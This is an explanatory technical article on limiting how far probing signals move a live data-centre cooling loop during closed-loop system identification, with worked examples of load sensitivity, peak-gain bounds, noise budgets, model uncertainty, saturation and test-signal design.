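# Limiting how far exploratory inputs move a live control system during online learning

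## The feedback loop in service and the signal added to learn about it

Most automatic control systems use feedback. A device measures a quantity, compares it with a target and adjusts an input to bring the two closer. Improving such a system usually requires a better model of the equipment it controls, and data from ordinary operation are often too poor to provide one. Engineers therefore add a small test signal to the input while the equipment stays in service, and record the response. The test signal disturbs the quantity that the system is meant to hold steady. Keeping that disturbance within a stated limit while still learning from it is a problem in control theory with roots in the statistical design of experiments.

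A cooling loop in a data centre has all the parts. Servers heat the air in a room, and a cooling unit draws the warm air in, cools it and blows it back. *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) describes a common arrangement: the controller takes the difference between the measured temperature of the returning air and its desired value, and adjusts the commanded temperature of the supply air accordingly, within physical limits. The room and the cooling unit together are the *plant*, the physical system under control. The return-air temperature is the plant's output, the supply-air command is its input, and the desired value is the *set-point*. *Noise* is the unpredictable remainder that moves the output without coming from the input, such as a burst of work on the servers or an error in the sensor. (Engineers often count larger, recognisable influences, like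 warmer water from the chiller, separately as disturbances.)

The controller and the output form a *closed loop* because each responds to the other. Cooling plants usually use a PID controller, which computes its correction from the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. *Grid-Interactive Thermal Management of AI Data Centers via Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes PID control as the industry standard and as purely reactive.

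### What ordinary operation leaves unknown

A PID controller can run for years on hand-tuned settings, but a controller that plans ahead needs a model to predict how the temperature will respond to a command. In *system identification*, engineers build a model from measurements by exciting the system with inputs, recording the outputs, and looking for a model that accounts for both. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also requires the model to hold for inputs outside the data used to build it, which is what makes the task hard.

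Good feedback makes it harder to learn how the system responds. While the controller holds the temperature near its set-point, the command and the temperature both barely change, and when the command does change, it is usually because the temperature did. The recorded data then mix the effect of the command on the temperature with the effect of the temperature on the command. Some loops still produce adequate data, under conditions described later, but this is not guaranteed.

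Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, trained one model of a large commercial server floor on a week of records from the existing PID controllers and another on three hours of deliberate exploration. The week of records held 56 times as much data but was less informative. The PID controllers had kept the air leaving each cooling unit at a fixed offset above the temperature of the water entering it, so a model could fit the records by reproducing that offset without capturing what the valves do. Where temperatures hardly varied, predicting no change also fitted well. When the team ran the floor on each of three models for about a day, the controller built on the PID records had the largest steady-state error. A day per model in one building is weak evidence for any exact figure, but the mechanism is general. *A Safety-Aware Direct Control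 Optimization Method for Industrial Data Center Cooling Systems* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, likewise describes production records as large but poor in distinct operating patterns.

For three hours, Lazic and colleagues let random walks set the fan speeds and valve openings in place of the PID controllers. They confined each walk to a range that past operation had shown to be safe, and capped the change from one 30-second step to the next. These rules limited the inputs, but the team started from a model that predicted no change at all, so they could not yet calculate how far the temperatures would move in response. Many plants cannot run without their controllers for three hours, so the experiment has to take place with the feedback active, which is called *closed-loop identification*.

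### The probe and the deviation it causes

In *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems*, Hu, Zachariah and colleagues (2025) keep the existing controller running and add a *probing signal* d to its command u, so the plant receives u + d. The probing signal is bounded, and its only purpose is to produce informative data. Without it, the plant would produce the *nominal output* y. With it, the plant produces y + δ, where δ is the *output deviation*. They treat δ as the disruption caused by the experiment, and the operator sets a *deviation limit*, the largest deviation that the plant's users will tolerate.

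A loop small enough to work by hand makes this concrete. Measure everything from the operating point, so that y = 0 means return air exactly at its set-point and u = 0 means the usual supply command. The plant obeys

y(t+1) = 0.9 y(t) + 0.5 u(t) + e(t+1),

where t counts samples and e is the noise. The controller is u(t) = −0.8 y(t): if the air is one degree too warm, the command drops by 0.8 degrees. (The numbers make for easy arithmetic and describe no actual building.) Putting the controller into the plant equation gives the nominal loop,

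y(t+1) = 0.9 y(t) − 0.4 y(t) + e(t+1) = 0.5 y(t) + e(t+1).

Feedback halves an error at every step, where the plant alone would leave nine tenths of it.

Now add the probe. The controller reacts to the output it actually measures, which is y + δ, and the plant receives the extra input d, so

y(t+1) + δ(t+1) = 0.5 [y(t) + δ(t)] + 0.5 d(t) + e(t+1).

Subtract the nominal loop, and both y and the noise drop out:

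δ(t+1) = 0.5 δ(t) + 0.5 d(t).

The noise cancels because the nominal run is a hypothetical run over the same period, with the same noise but without the probe. The subtraction also requires the loop to be linear, and real cooling equipment is only approximately linear. Lazic and colleagues acknowledge this about their own plant, but found a linear approximation good enough in the range where they operated it.

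A single probe of 0.2 moves the output by 0.1 one step later, and this deviation shrinks to 0.05 and then 0.025 over the next two steps. If the experimenter holds the probe at 0.2, the deviation rises towards 0.2. Without feedback, the same constant probe would push the output towards 1.0, so the feedback that makes the ordinary record so uninformative also reduces the probe's effect.

### Why nobody can measure the deviation

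Suppose the loop starts at rest, and the experimenter applies the probe 0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2 while the noise is 0.10, −0.20, 0.05, 0.10.

| t | Probe d(t) | Noise e(t) | Nominal output y(t) | Deviation δ(t) | Actual output y(t) + δ(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −0.20 | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.05 | −0.025 | −0.025 | −0.05 |
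| 4 | – | 0.10 | 0.0875 | −0.1125 | −0.025 |

The operator knows the probe and can read the last column off the thermometer, but cannot observe the three columns between them. At t = 2 the thermometer shows air exactly at the set-point because the noise happened to cancel the 0.15 displacement caused by the probe. Repeating the run without the probe would not recover the nominal output, since the noise would be different.

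The operator has to compute the deviation δ from the record of the probe and a model of the loop, so an error in the model becomes an error in δ. Suppose the engineer has estimated the plant's input coefficient as 0.3 when it is really 0.5. The computed deviation then follows δ(t+1) = 0.66 δ(t) + 0.3 d(t), which gives about 0.10 at t = 2, while the true value is 0.15. If the deviation limit is 0.12, the computed value is within the limit but the plant exceeds it, and the operator can't detect this from any sensor reading at that moment.

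The safety calculation requires the same model that the experiment is meant to produce. Hu and colleagues therefore use the latest estimates to recompute the deviation at every step. In their simulations, where the true system was available for comparison, the deviation could exceed the limit during the first samples, but it fell within the limit as the estimates improved.

### The same loop as a transfer function

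Engineers rarely write these recursions out. A *transfer function* describes a linear system by the ratio of its output to its input, after a transform that turns delays into multiplications. With q⁻¹ standing for a delay of one sample, the plant in the example is G = 0.5q⁻¹ / (1 − 0.9q⁻¹) and the controller is K = 0.8. The transfer function from the probe to the deviation is

G / (1 + GK) = 0.5q⁻¹ / (1 − 0.5q⁻¹),

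which is the deviation equation in another notation. Its name is the *load sensitivity*. The controller appears in it, so the same probe on the same plant causes a different deviation under a different controller.

The *impulse response* is the sequence of outputs that follows a single input of size one. For the load sensitivity of the example it runs 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. Any probe is a train of such single inputs, and in a linear loop their effects add up:

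δ(t) = 0.5 d(t−1) + 0.25 d(t−2) + 0.125 d(t−3) + …

The sum of the absolute values in this sequence is the *peak gain*, from which the largest safe probe follows.

Identification needs a class of candidate models to choose from. Hu and colleagues use the *ARMAX* class, short for autoregressive moving average with exogenous input. An ARMAX model has the form

A(q) y(t) = B(q) u(t) + C(q) e(t),

where A, B and C are polynomials in q⁻¹. The coefficients of A state how the output depends on its own past, those of B how it depends on past inputs (including any delay before an input takes effect), and those of C how a shock of noise lingers over later samples. In the running example A = 1 − 0.9q⁻¹, B = 0.5q⁻¹ and C = 1, so there are two numbers to estimate. The first system on which Hu and colleagues tested their method has seven. Lazic and colleagues used the simpler ARX form, in which C = 1,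 with the last five samples as the relevant past. Once the experimenter has estimates of A and B, and knows the controller, the load sensitivity and its impulse response follow by arithmetic.

### Fixed and learning controllers

The controller in the example is a *fixed controller*: its rule, −0.8 times the output, is known and doesn't change during the experiment. A *learning controller* changes its rule in response to the data it collects while it runs. The cooling controller of Lazic and colleagues was a learning controller. After the exploration phase, it computed fan speeds and valve openings every 30 seconds from its model's predictions, and it kept updating the model whenever a prediction missed by more than two standard deviations of the noise. A probe in such a loop changes the data and therefore the rule, and the changed rule continues to affect the output after the probe ends.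 The actual run and the hypothetical run without the probe then have different controllers, so the subtraction that produced the deviation equation no longer works. This is the main problem with applying fixed-controller bounds to controllers that learn.

### Dual control and safe exploration

An input can steer a plant and investigate it at the same time. Feldbaum (1960), in *Dual control theory. I*, introduced this idea as *dual control* and posed the problem of designing a closed-loop system that is statistically optimal in both roles. The roles compete because an input that steers well on present knowledge tends to keep the plant steady, which reveals little about how it behaves. Dynamic programming solves the problem in principle by working backwards from the end of the task through every state of knowledge that the controller might reach, but this usually takes far too much computation,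 so engineers have mostly used approximations. In a typical approximation, from Liu and Khosravi's *Safe Performance-aware Online Input Design* (2026), the controller minimises at each step a predicted control cost minus a weighted measure of the information that the inputs will yield.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its rule by trying actions and scoring the results, has the same conflict between exploration and exploitation, and is where the later phrase *safe exploration* comes from. Cooling plants are a clear example of the need for it. *A Central Chilled Water Plant Model for Designing Learning-Based Controllers* (2025) points out that exploration can drive a plant outside its safe operating conditions, and that a reinforcement-learning controller learns the constraints implicitly, from the poor rewards it gets when it violates them. In a building in use, each violation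 can leave the people or machines inside with too little cooling.

Work on safe exploration usually limits the output itself, whatever moves it. Liu and Khosravi do this, and they object that the method of Hu and colleagues limits only the movement that the probe adds and relies on a known controller that already stabilises the plant. The objection is accurate. At t = 1 in the table above, a deviation limit of 0.12 is met even though the output is 0.20 from its set-point, because half of that distance comes from noise that would be present without the probe.

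## Setting the limit and computing the largest safe probe

An operator usually starts from an alarm. Suppose the alarm in the cooling example sounds when the return air is 0.25 degrees above or below its set-point. This is an *output limit* because it applies to the temperature itself, whatever moves it. Liu and Khosravi rightly object that a deviation limit does not guard against this alarm, because it covers only the movement that the probe causes. The operator can therefore budget the distance to the alarm by setting aside room for everything else that moves the output and giving the probe what remains.

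### A budget for the distance to the alarm

Suppose the noise e has a standard deviation of 0.03. In the nominal loop, each error is half the previous one plus new noise, so the variance σ² of the output satisfies σ² = 0.25σ² + 0.03², which gives σ = 0.035. Three standard deviations take up about 0.10 of the 0.25 and leave about 0.15 for the probe. The unrounded figures are 0.104 and 0.146, and an engineer should round the probe's share down. Without the controller, the same noise would produce a standard deviation of 0.069, and three standard deviations would take up 0.21.

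If the noise is Gaussian, about one sample in 740 lies more than three standard deviations above the mean. With a sample every 30 seconds, a probe that holds the output at the top of its share would set off the alarm on about four samples a day. An operator who accepts one such sample a month needs a margin of about 4.2 standard deviations, which leaves 0.10 for the probe.

The noise may also not be Gaussian. Hu and colleagues assume only that it has zero mean, a fixed variance, no correlation between samples and a continuous distribution. Under these assumptions alone, Chebyshev's inequality allows up to one sample in nine to lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. A burst of work on the servers can make large errors more common than a Gaussian distribution predicts.

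The noise allowance also doesn't cover disturbances that push the output in one direction. If warmer water from the chiller adds 0.02 to every sample, the nominal output settles 0.04 above its set-point, and the probe's share drops from 0.15 to 0.11. A planned change of set-point or a known sensor offset needs its own entry in the budget. Hu and colleagues also allow separate upper and lower deviation limits. An operator with a second alarm for cold air at −0.40 could let the probe lower the temperature by 0.30 but raise it by only 0.15.

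Liu and Khosravi use this kind of budget. At one point in their scheme, they add a small random perturbation to the input to keep the data informative, and they shrink the permitted input and output ranges by the most that the perturbation could contribute. Their output limit applies to the noise-free output because the noise in their model is measurement error and doesn't affect the plant. In a server room, part of the noise is real heat, so the operator has to subtract the noise from the permitted output range as well.

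Even a small share left for the probe can be useful. In one of the systems that Hu and colleagues simulated, noise alone would give the plant's output a standard deviation of about 0.038. With a deviation limit of 0.02, roughly half of that, the estimates converged much faster than without a probe.

### From the probe to the deviation

To turn a deviation limit into a limit on the probe, the engineer needs to know how far a given probe moves the output. The load sensitivity, which the running example produced by subtracting two recursions, follows for any linear loop in the same way. Let G be the plant, K the controller, r the set-point and H the filter through which the noise reaches the output. With the probe running,

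y + δ = G[K(r − y − δ) + d] + He,

and without it,

y = GK(r − y) + He.

Subtracting removes the set-point and the noise and leaves δ = −GKδ + Gd. Collecting the terms in δ gives

δ = G / (1 + GK) · d.

To get numbers from this, write the plant as G = B/A, with any delay included in B, and the controller as K = L/M. The load sensitivity becomes BM / (AM + BL). In the running example A = 1 − 0.9q⁻¹, B = 0.5q⁻¹, L = 0.8 and M = 1, so the denominator is 1 − 0.5q⁻¹. Hu and colleagues then compute the impulse response g₁, g₂, … one value at a time:

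gᵢ = b̃ᵢ − (ã₁gᵢ₋₁ + ã₂gᵢ₋₂ + … ),

where the b̃ are the coefficients of BM and the ã those of AM + BL. For the example this gives 0.5, then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and so on.

The deviation is the sum of past probe values weighted by these terms, so if the probe never exceeds D in size, then

|δ(t)| ≤ D (|g₁| + |g₂| + |g₃| + …).

The sum in brackets is the peak gain. A smaller number would not bound the deviation for every probe, because a probe could equal +D wherever the corresponding g is positive and −D wherever it is negative, and the deviation would then approach the bound. The largest probe amplitude that is safe for every pattern is therefore the deviation limit divided by the peak gain.

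Control engineers also call this quantity the ℓ₁ gain or the peak-to-peak gain. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) recommends such gains for signals that are bounded but persistent, as both probes and attacks can be. *Applying the Z-transform for the static analysis of floating-point numerical filters* (2007) treats the same problem for software filters and points out that an unstable filter has no finite bound, because some bounded input will eventually drive its output above any given level.

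In the running example, the peak gain with feedback is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1. Without feedback, it is 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + … = 5. The deviation limit of 0.15 therefore allows a probe of 0.15 with feedback and 0.03 without it. The sum has infinitely many terms, but with feedback the terms after the tenth add up to only 0.001. Hu and colleagues keep 50 terms in their simulations.

### Peak limits and limits on average power

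Probes of the same amplitude can move the output by very different amounts. The table compares three such probes in the running example. The root mean square is the square root of the average squared deviation, so it measures average power.

| Probe of amplitude D | Root-mean-square deviation | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | D | D |
| Random choice of +D or −D at each sample | 0.58 D | D |
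| Alternating +D, −D | 0.33 D | 0.50 D on the first sample, then settling to 0.33 D |

The alternating probe moves the output least because each push partly undoes the previous one. The first push has no earlier push to undo, so the deviation starts higher, at half of D. Making the first push two thirds of the normal size removes this excess.

The two columns differ most for the random probe. Its deviation spreads evenly from −D to D, and its magnitude exceeds 0.9 D in one sample out of ten. If the operator applies the limit of 0.15 to the root mean square, the random probe may have an amplitude of 0.26, and the magnitude of the deviation will exceed 0.15 in 42 per cent of samples. Engineers often limit average power in this way when they design a test signal in advance. Such a limit suits a plant in which damage accumulates, such as wear on a valve, but it does not protect against an alarm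 that a single sample can trigger.

The peak bound is conservative because it allows for the worst noise and the worst deviation occurring together. With a random probe of 0.146 and independent Gaussian noise, the output passes the alarm level in about one sample in 11,000, or once every four days with 30-second sampling. If the deviation stayed at its limit, the output would pass the alarm level four times a day.

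Hu and colleagues plot the mean size of the deviation over 100 simulated runs against a limit that applies to every sample, so individual runs can exceed the limit even when the mean is below it. They also show the band between the 5th and 95th percentiles for the first 100 samples, but this still leaves out the 5 per cent of runs with the largest deviations.

### Why a constant probe is not always the worst

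In the running example, a constant probe reaches the peak bound. *Polyhedral Estimation of L-1 and L-infinity Incremental Gains of Nonlinear Systems* (2022) gives the general condition for this, which is that the impulse response is never negative. The peak gain then equals the gain at zero frequency, which is the steady effect of a constant input, so an engineer could measure it with a simple step test.

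Most cooling controllers break this condition, because a PID controller also acts on the accumulated past error. Replace the rule in the example by

u(t) = −y(t) − 0.2 [y(0) + y(1) + … + y(t)].

The impulse response of the load sensitivity is now 0.5, 0.15, −0.005, −0.067, −0.084 and so on. The positive terms sum to 0.65 and the negative terms to −0.65. A constant probe pushes the output to 0.65 D after two samples, and then the accumulated error cancels it completely.

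A step test would therefore suggest a peak gain of 0.65, but the sum of absolute values is 1.3. The worst probe stays at −D until the controller has cancelled it and then switches to +D. The new probe and the correction for the old one then push the output in the same direction, and two samples later the deviation is 1.3 D. The controllers in the simulations of Hu and colleagues also accumulate past errors, so a step test can underestimate their worst-case deviation too.

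### When the model is uncertain

All of these gains assume that the engineer knows the plant, and the experiment exists because nobody knows it well. Suppose that earlier tests have established only that the coefficient 0.9 lies somewhere between 0.8 and 1.1, and the coefficient 0.5 somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. Call them a and b. With the original controller, u = −0.8y, the deviation obeys

δ(t+1) = (a − 0.8b) δ(t) + b d(t).

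The factor a − 0.8b lies between 0.24 and 0.86 for every plant in the set. The loop is therefore stable, its impulse response is never negative, and the peak gain is b / (1 − a + 0.8b).

| a | b | Peak gain | Largest probe for a deviation limit of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.100 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.147 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.109 |
| 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.52 | 0.066 |
| 1.1 | 0.3 | 2.14 | 0.047 |

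The worst case is a plant that amplifies its own errors (a = 1.1) and responds weakly to the controller (b = 0.3). If the output may move by at most 0.1, the largest safe probe for this plant is 0.047, less than half the 0.1 calculated from the central estimate. A probe of 0.1 could move the output by 0.21.

The share reserved for noise has to change too. In the worst plant, the closed-loop noise has a standard deviation of 0.059, so three standard deviations take up 0.18 of the distance to the alarm. The remaining 0.074, divided by 2.14, allows a probe of 0.034. The budget for the known plant allowed a probe more than four times as large.

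Records of normal operation can recover part of this loss before any probing. Without a probe the output obeys y(t+1) = (a − 0.8b) y(t) + e(t+1), so a long record is enough to estimate a − 0.8b, though not a and b separately. If the estimate is 0.5, the peak gain is b/0.5, which is at most 1.4 for the values of b still possible. The limit of 0.1 then allows a probe of 0.071.

Checking the corners of the set works in this example because the peak gain only rises, or only falls, as either coefficient moves across its interval. With more coefficients, the worst plant may lie inside the set, and checking only the corners can miss it. *Robust peak-to-peak gain analysis using integral quadratic constraints* (Schwenkel, Köhler and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to compute a guaranteed upper bound on the worst peak gain over the whole set.

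Their argument uses something like stored energy. In the running example, take δ² as the energy. Since (x + y)² is never more than 2x² + 2y²,

δ(t+1)² = [0.5δ(t) + 0.5d(t)]² ≤ 0.5δ(t)² + 0.5d(t)².

Half of the energy disappears at each step and the probe adds at most 0.5D², so a deviation that starts at zero cannot exceed D. This gives the same peak gain of 1 without summing the impulse response. For larger systems, Schwenkel and colleagues use an optimisation program to search for an energy function and decay rate that work for every model in the set.

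The result is an upper bound, so it may make the probe smaller than necessary but never too large. The method also covers coefficients that drift during the experiment, for example when a filter clogs. If the coefficients are known to stay constant, the bound can be tighter.

No bound exists if the loop is unstable under any model that the engineer has not ruled out. For example, if b could be as low as 0.12 while a is 1.1, then a − 0.8b could reach 1.004, above the stability limit of 1. The peak gain over the set is then infinite, and no probe, however small, can be shown to be safe.

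### Treating the probe as extra disturbance

The methods so far fit the probe to a fixed controller. In *Near-Optimal Design of Safe Output Feedback Controllers from Noisy Data*, Furieri, Guo and colleagues (2021) instead design the controller for the experiment. They start from a rough estimate of the plant with a known error bound, and assume that input noise never exceeds w and measurement noise never exceeds v. They then look for a feedback rule that keeps outputs and inputs within their limits for every plant and every noise sequence that these bounds allow.

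For a known plant, their condition on an upper output limit has the form

v × (sum of absolute responses to measurement noise) + w × (sum of absolute responses to input noise) + effect of the starting state ≤ limit.

The sums are peak gains, and the response of the output to input noise is the load sensitivity. A probe enters the plant at the same place as the input noise, so to allow for a probe of size D, Furieri and colleagues replace w by w + D and solve the design problem again. Any controller that satisfies the new conditions can run with the probe added.

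An error in the model makes the conditions stricter. If the estimate of the plant is wrong, each command produces an output error, and the controller responds with another command that produces a further error. Let ε be the bound on the model error and τ a cap on how strongly the controller's commands respond to measurement noise. The contributions then add up like 1 + ετ + (ετ)² + …, which equals 1/(1 − ετ) when ετ < 1, and the guarantee fails at ετ = 1. The noise terms grow by similar factors, so a poor model or an aggressive controller reduces the largest safe probe.

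In the running example, suppose the noise e never exceeds 0.09. The plant multiplies inputs by 0.5, so this is equivalent to input noise of up to 0.18. With a peak gain of 1, the condition (0.18 + D) × 1 ≤ 0.25 allows a probe of up to 0.07. The earlier budget, with three standard deviations of random noise, allowed 0.15. The new limit is smaller because bounded noise may push in the same direction at every step, which independent random noise almost never does.

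A redesigned controller can recover more than this. The rule u = −1.8y cancels each error in the known plant in a single step, so the peak gain falls to 0.5 and the probe may be as large as 0.32. For the uncertain plant, the same rule reduces the worst peak gain from 2.14 to 1.30. However, the redesigned controller reacts more than twice as strongly to everything it measures, including sensor errors, so it needs more range from the actuator, the device that carries out its commands.

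Furieri and colleagues simulated how much robustness to model error worsens control performance, with noise of up to 1 on both the input and the measurement and an output limit of 5.5. They measured performance by a cost that combines the sizes of the outputs and inputs. The best controller for the exactly known plant had a cost of 69.9, while the controller that was safe for every model error up to 0.01 had a cost of 140.5 on the same plant. The simulation included no probe, so it does not directly measure how much exploration would add to the cost.

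The method's guarantee covers only a fixed number of steps, and the simulation had eleven commands. The noise must have a hard bound, which Gaussian noise lacks. Many plant owners will refuse to replace a trusted controller for an experiment. Furieri and colleagues state that nobody can guarantee safe exploration without some prior information about the plant.

### What the calculation assumes

The peak-gain bound for an existing controller depends on four assumptions: the plant is linear over the range in which it moves during the experiment, the loop is stable under every model that hasn't been ruled out, the engineer knows the controller, and the actuator carries out every command in full.

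For a nonlinear plant, the counterpart of the peak gain is an *incremental gain*, which bounds the distance between two outputs relative to the distance between their inputs. The incremental gain is harder to compute.

It is easy to be wrong about the controller's settings. If a technician has lowered the controller gain from 0.8 to 0.4 without recording it, the peak gain in the running example is 1.67, and a probe sized for a deviation of 0.15 can cause a deviation of 0.25.

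*Saturation* violates the last assumption. An actuator saturates when a command exceeds what it can deliver, such as when a valve is fully open or a fan is at full speed. While the actuator is saturated, changing the command doesn't change the plant's input, so there is no feedback and the load sensitivity no longer describes the loop.

The worst plant in the uncertain set has a = 1.1 and b = 0.3. Suppose its cooling command is limited to 0.06 in either direction. Noise has carried the nominal output to 0.17, and a probe within the approved 0.047 has added 0.02. The controller computes a command of about −0.14 without the probe and −0.15 with it, but the limit reduces both to −0.06. If there is no further noise, each output then follows y(t+1) = 1.1 y(t) − 0.018. Full cooling exactly balances the growth at 0.18. The nominal output starts below that point and recovers, but the output with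 the probe starts at 0.19 and keeps growing.

| Samples later | Nominal output | Output with the probe | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.170 | 0.190 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.164 | 0.196 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 0.154 | 0.206 | 0.052 |
| 17 | 0.129 | 0.231 | 0.101 |

The deviation grows by 10% at every sample and passes the limit of 0.1 after 17 samples. The temperature sets off the alarm at 0.25 after 21 samples. Switching off the probe during this time would not help, because the probe already has no effect on the actuator.

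Saturation is less dangerous when the plant is stable without its controller. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, saturation leaves the next deviation somewhere between 0.9δ and 0.5δ + 0.5d, so it cannot exceed D if δ does not. The bound on the deviation still holds, but the share of the budget set aside for noise becomes too small. As the actuator spends more time at its limit, the standard deviation of the noise rises from 0.035 towards 0.069, its value without feedback.

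The actuator's range therefore needs a separate check. The probe changes the plant's input by d − 0.8δ, because the controller responds to the deviation that the probe causes. The impulse response is 1, −0.4, −0.2, −0.1 and so on, with a peak gain of 1.8, so a probe of 0.15 can move the input by up to 0.27. The controller's ordinary response to noise adds another 0.08 at three standard deviations, so the actuator needs a range of 0.35 on either side of its usual position. Hu and colleagues limit the probe but not the total input, so the engineer has to make this check. Furieri and colleagues, and Liu and Khosravi, include input limits in the optimisation itself.

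## Choosing a test signal before the experiment

The peak gain gives an amplitude that is safe for every probe pattern, including those no engineer would choose. If the engineer fixes the pattern in advance, they can use a model of the loop to calculate the deviation at each sample and compare the largest value with the limit. The pattern also determines what the engineer can learn from the experiment.

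Any probe is a sum of sinusoids of different frequencies, and its *power spectrum* describes how its average squared size is divided among them. A linear loop returns each sinusoid at the same frequency, scaled and shifted in time. In the running example, the loop passes very slow sinusoids to the output at full size and reduces the fastest one, which changes sign at every sample, to a third of its size. The data provide information about the plant mainly at the frequencies where the probe has power.

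### Steps, binary signals and sums of sinusoids

A *step* raises the input by a fixed amount and holds it there. Almost all of its power lies at very low frequencies, so it reveals the plant's steady response well but its fast response only in the few samples after the change. A step is even less informative under the controller that also acts on the accumulated error, because that controller cancels it, returning the plant's total input to its starting value after about 20 samples.

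A *pseudo-random binary signal* switches between +D and −D in a fixed sequence that looks random. A shift register can generate it by storing a row of bits and computing each new bit from some of the earlier ones. With seven bits, the longest sequences repeat after 127 samples and spread their power almost evenly over all frequencies. They stay at one value for at most seven samples in a row, which is enough to push the output in the running example to within 2 per cent of the peak bound. Holding each value for several samples moves power towards low frequencies.

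A *multisine* is a sum of sinusoids at frequencies that the engineer selects. It has no power at other frequencies, so the engineer can leave out any frequency at which the plant is easily disturbed. The response to each sinusoid gives the plant's gain and delay at that frequency.

The relative timing of the sinusoids affects the peak of their sum. If two equal sinusoids, one three times as fast as the other, reach their maxima together, the sum peaks at twice the amplitude of either. Reversing the sign of the faster one lowers the peak to 1.54 times that amplitude without changing the power at either frequency. The *crest factor*, which is the peak divided by the root mean square, therefore drops from 2 to 1.54. A single sinusoid has a crest factor of 1.41, and a binary signal has the lowest possible value, 1. Hägg, Larsson and Hjalmarsson (2013), in *Robust and Adaptive Excitation Signal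 Generation for Input and Output Constrained Systems*, note that the best timing is hard to compute and that engineers use reasonable heuristics instead. Because the loop delays and shrinks each sinusoid differently, a probe with a low crest factor can still produce a deviation with a high one. When the limit is on the deviation, the engineer should choose the timing that gives the deviation a low peak.

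The table compares four signals in the running example, where the controller is u = −0.8y, the noise has standard deviation 0.03 and the deviation limit is 0.15. Each experiment lasts 100 samples, or 50 minutes. The last two columns give the standard errors (typical estimation errors) that least-squares estimates of the plant's coefficients, a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, would have.

| Probe | Amplitude | Largest deviation | Error in a | Error in b |
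|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.023 | 0.079 |
| Random binary, new value at each sample | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.036 | 0.020 |
| Random binary, each value held for 4 samples | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.023 | 0.025 |
| Two sinusoids, with periods of 24 and 8 samples | 0.10 and 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.030 | 0.028 |

The step estimates a well, because a determines how slowly the plant's response decays, but leaves an error of 16 per cent in b. The fast binary signal estimates b well but a poorly. A binary signal that holds each value for two minutes gives nearly the best result in both columns without increasing the peak deviation. The sinusoids do slightly worse because of their higher crest factor. They must also fade in, since a sudden start adds a transient that can exceed the limit.

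### The relay test

To tune a PID controller, engineers often need only the plant's response at one frequency. In a classical method, they raise the controller's proportional gain until the loop oscillates steadily, then compute the settings from that gain and the period of the oscillation. However, nobody can predict how far the output will swing during this test, as Control Engineering's *Relay Method Automates PID Loop Tuning* explains.

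In *Automatic Tuning of Simple Regulators with Specifications on Phase and Amplitude Margins*, Åström and Hägglund (1984) replaced the controller with a relay during the test. The relay sets the plant's input to +h when the output is below its set-point and to −h when it is above. The plant responds late, so the output overshoots the set-point before it turns, and the loop usually settles into a steady oscillation. The relay height h sets the amplitude of that oscillation, and halving h halves the amplitude if the plant is linear and the relay switches exactly at the set-point.

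The relay's output is a square wave. The sinusoid at the square wave's own frequency has amplitude 4h/π and carries 81 per cent of its power. The rest lies at three, five and more times that frequency, where most plants respond weakly, as Hägglund and Åström, in *Method and an apparatus in tuning a PID-regulator*, point out in their patent. The plant's output is therefore close to a sinusoid of some amplitude A. For such an input the relay acts like a gain of

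N(A) = 4h / (πA),

which is its *describing function*. A steady oscillation requires the plant's response multiplied by N(A) to equal −1, meaning that a signal returns from a trip round the loop at its original size. N(A) is thus an estimate of the *ultimate gain*, the proportional gain at which the loop would oscillate without a relay.

Suppose a slower cooling plant has a steady gain of 5, a time constant of 5 minutes and a pure delay of 1 minute. With a relay height of 0.16, the output heads towards +0.8 or −0.8 but turns back one minute after it crosses the set-point, so its amplitude is

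A = 0.8 × (1 − e^(−1/5)) = 0.145.

The formula gives an ultimate gain of 4 × 0.16 / (π × 0.145) = 1.40, which is 17 per cent below the plant's exact value of 1.70. The period of 3.67 minutes is close to the exact 3.72. In *Recent Advances in Relay Feedback Methods*, Åström, Lee and colleagues warn of significant errors when a plant has a long delay or tends to oscillate, and describe modified relays that reduce these errors.

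An operator who doesn't know the plant can begin with a relay height of 0.05, measure a swing of 0.045 and then scale the height up. Noise can flip the relay whenever the output is near the set-point. The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, in which the relay switches only after the output has passed the set-point by a margin. The margin also enlarges the swing. In this example, a margin of 0.05 raises the amplitude from 0.145 to 0.186, and the relay height must drop to 0.12 to bring it down to 0.15.

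A deviation limit doesn't fit a relay test well because the normal controller is out of the loop, so the output is no longer the nominal output plus the effect of a probe. The operator has to limit the output itself and leave room for noise under relay control. Some variants avoid this problem. Schei (1994), for example, assumes that a stable, conservative controller is already in place and excites the loop through a relay and a filter connected to the measurement.

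The relay test can take a long time on a slow plant. In a case reported by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019), an automatic tuner took six hours to tune a temperature loop on a distillation column. After the operator started it, the tuner lowered the proportional gain, lengthened the integral time and added derivative action without further manual work, and the loop then performed well. However, the test identifies only a single point on the frequency response, which is too little for a controller that plans ahead with a full model.

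### Plant-friendly signals and the least-costly experiment

An identification experiment is *plant-friendly* if it causes little disruption to normal operation. In *Plant friendly input design for system identification in closed loop*, Narasimhan and Bombois list the usual restrictions: the length of the experiment, the amplitudes of the input and output, and the *move size*, which is the change in the input from one sample to the next. Large moves wear out valves and actuators. In the running example, the fast binary probe changes value at about half of all samples, and the version that holds each value for four samples changes at one in eight.

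Engineers traditionally set a limit on the probe's power and looked for the most accurate model they could get within it. Bombois, Scorletti and colleagues (2006), in *Least costly identification experiment for control*, instead first work out how accurate the model must be to design a better controller, then look for the experiment that achieves this accuracy with the least disturbance. Pursuing more accuracy than this would reduce production quality unnecessarily.

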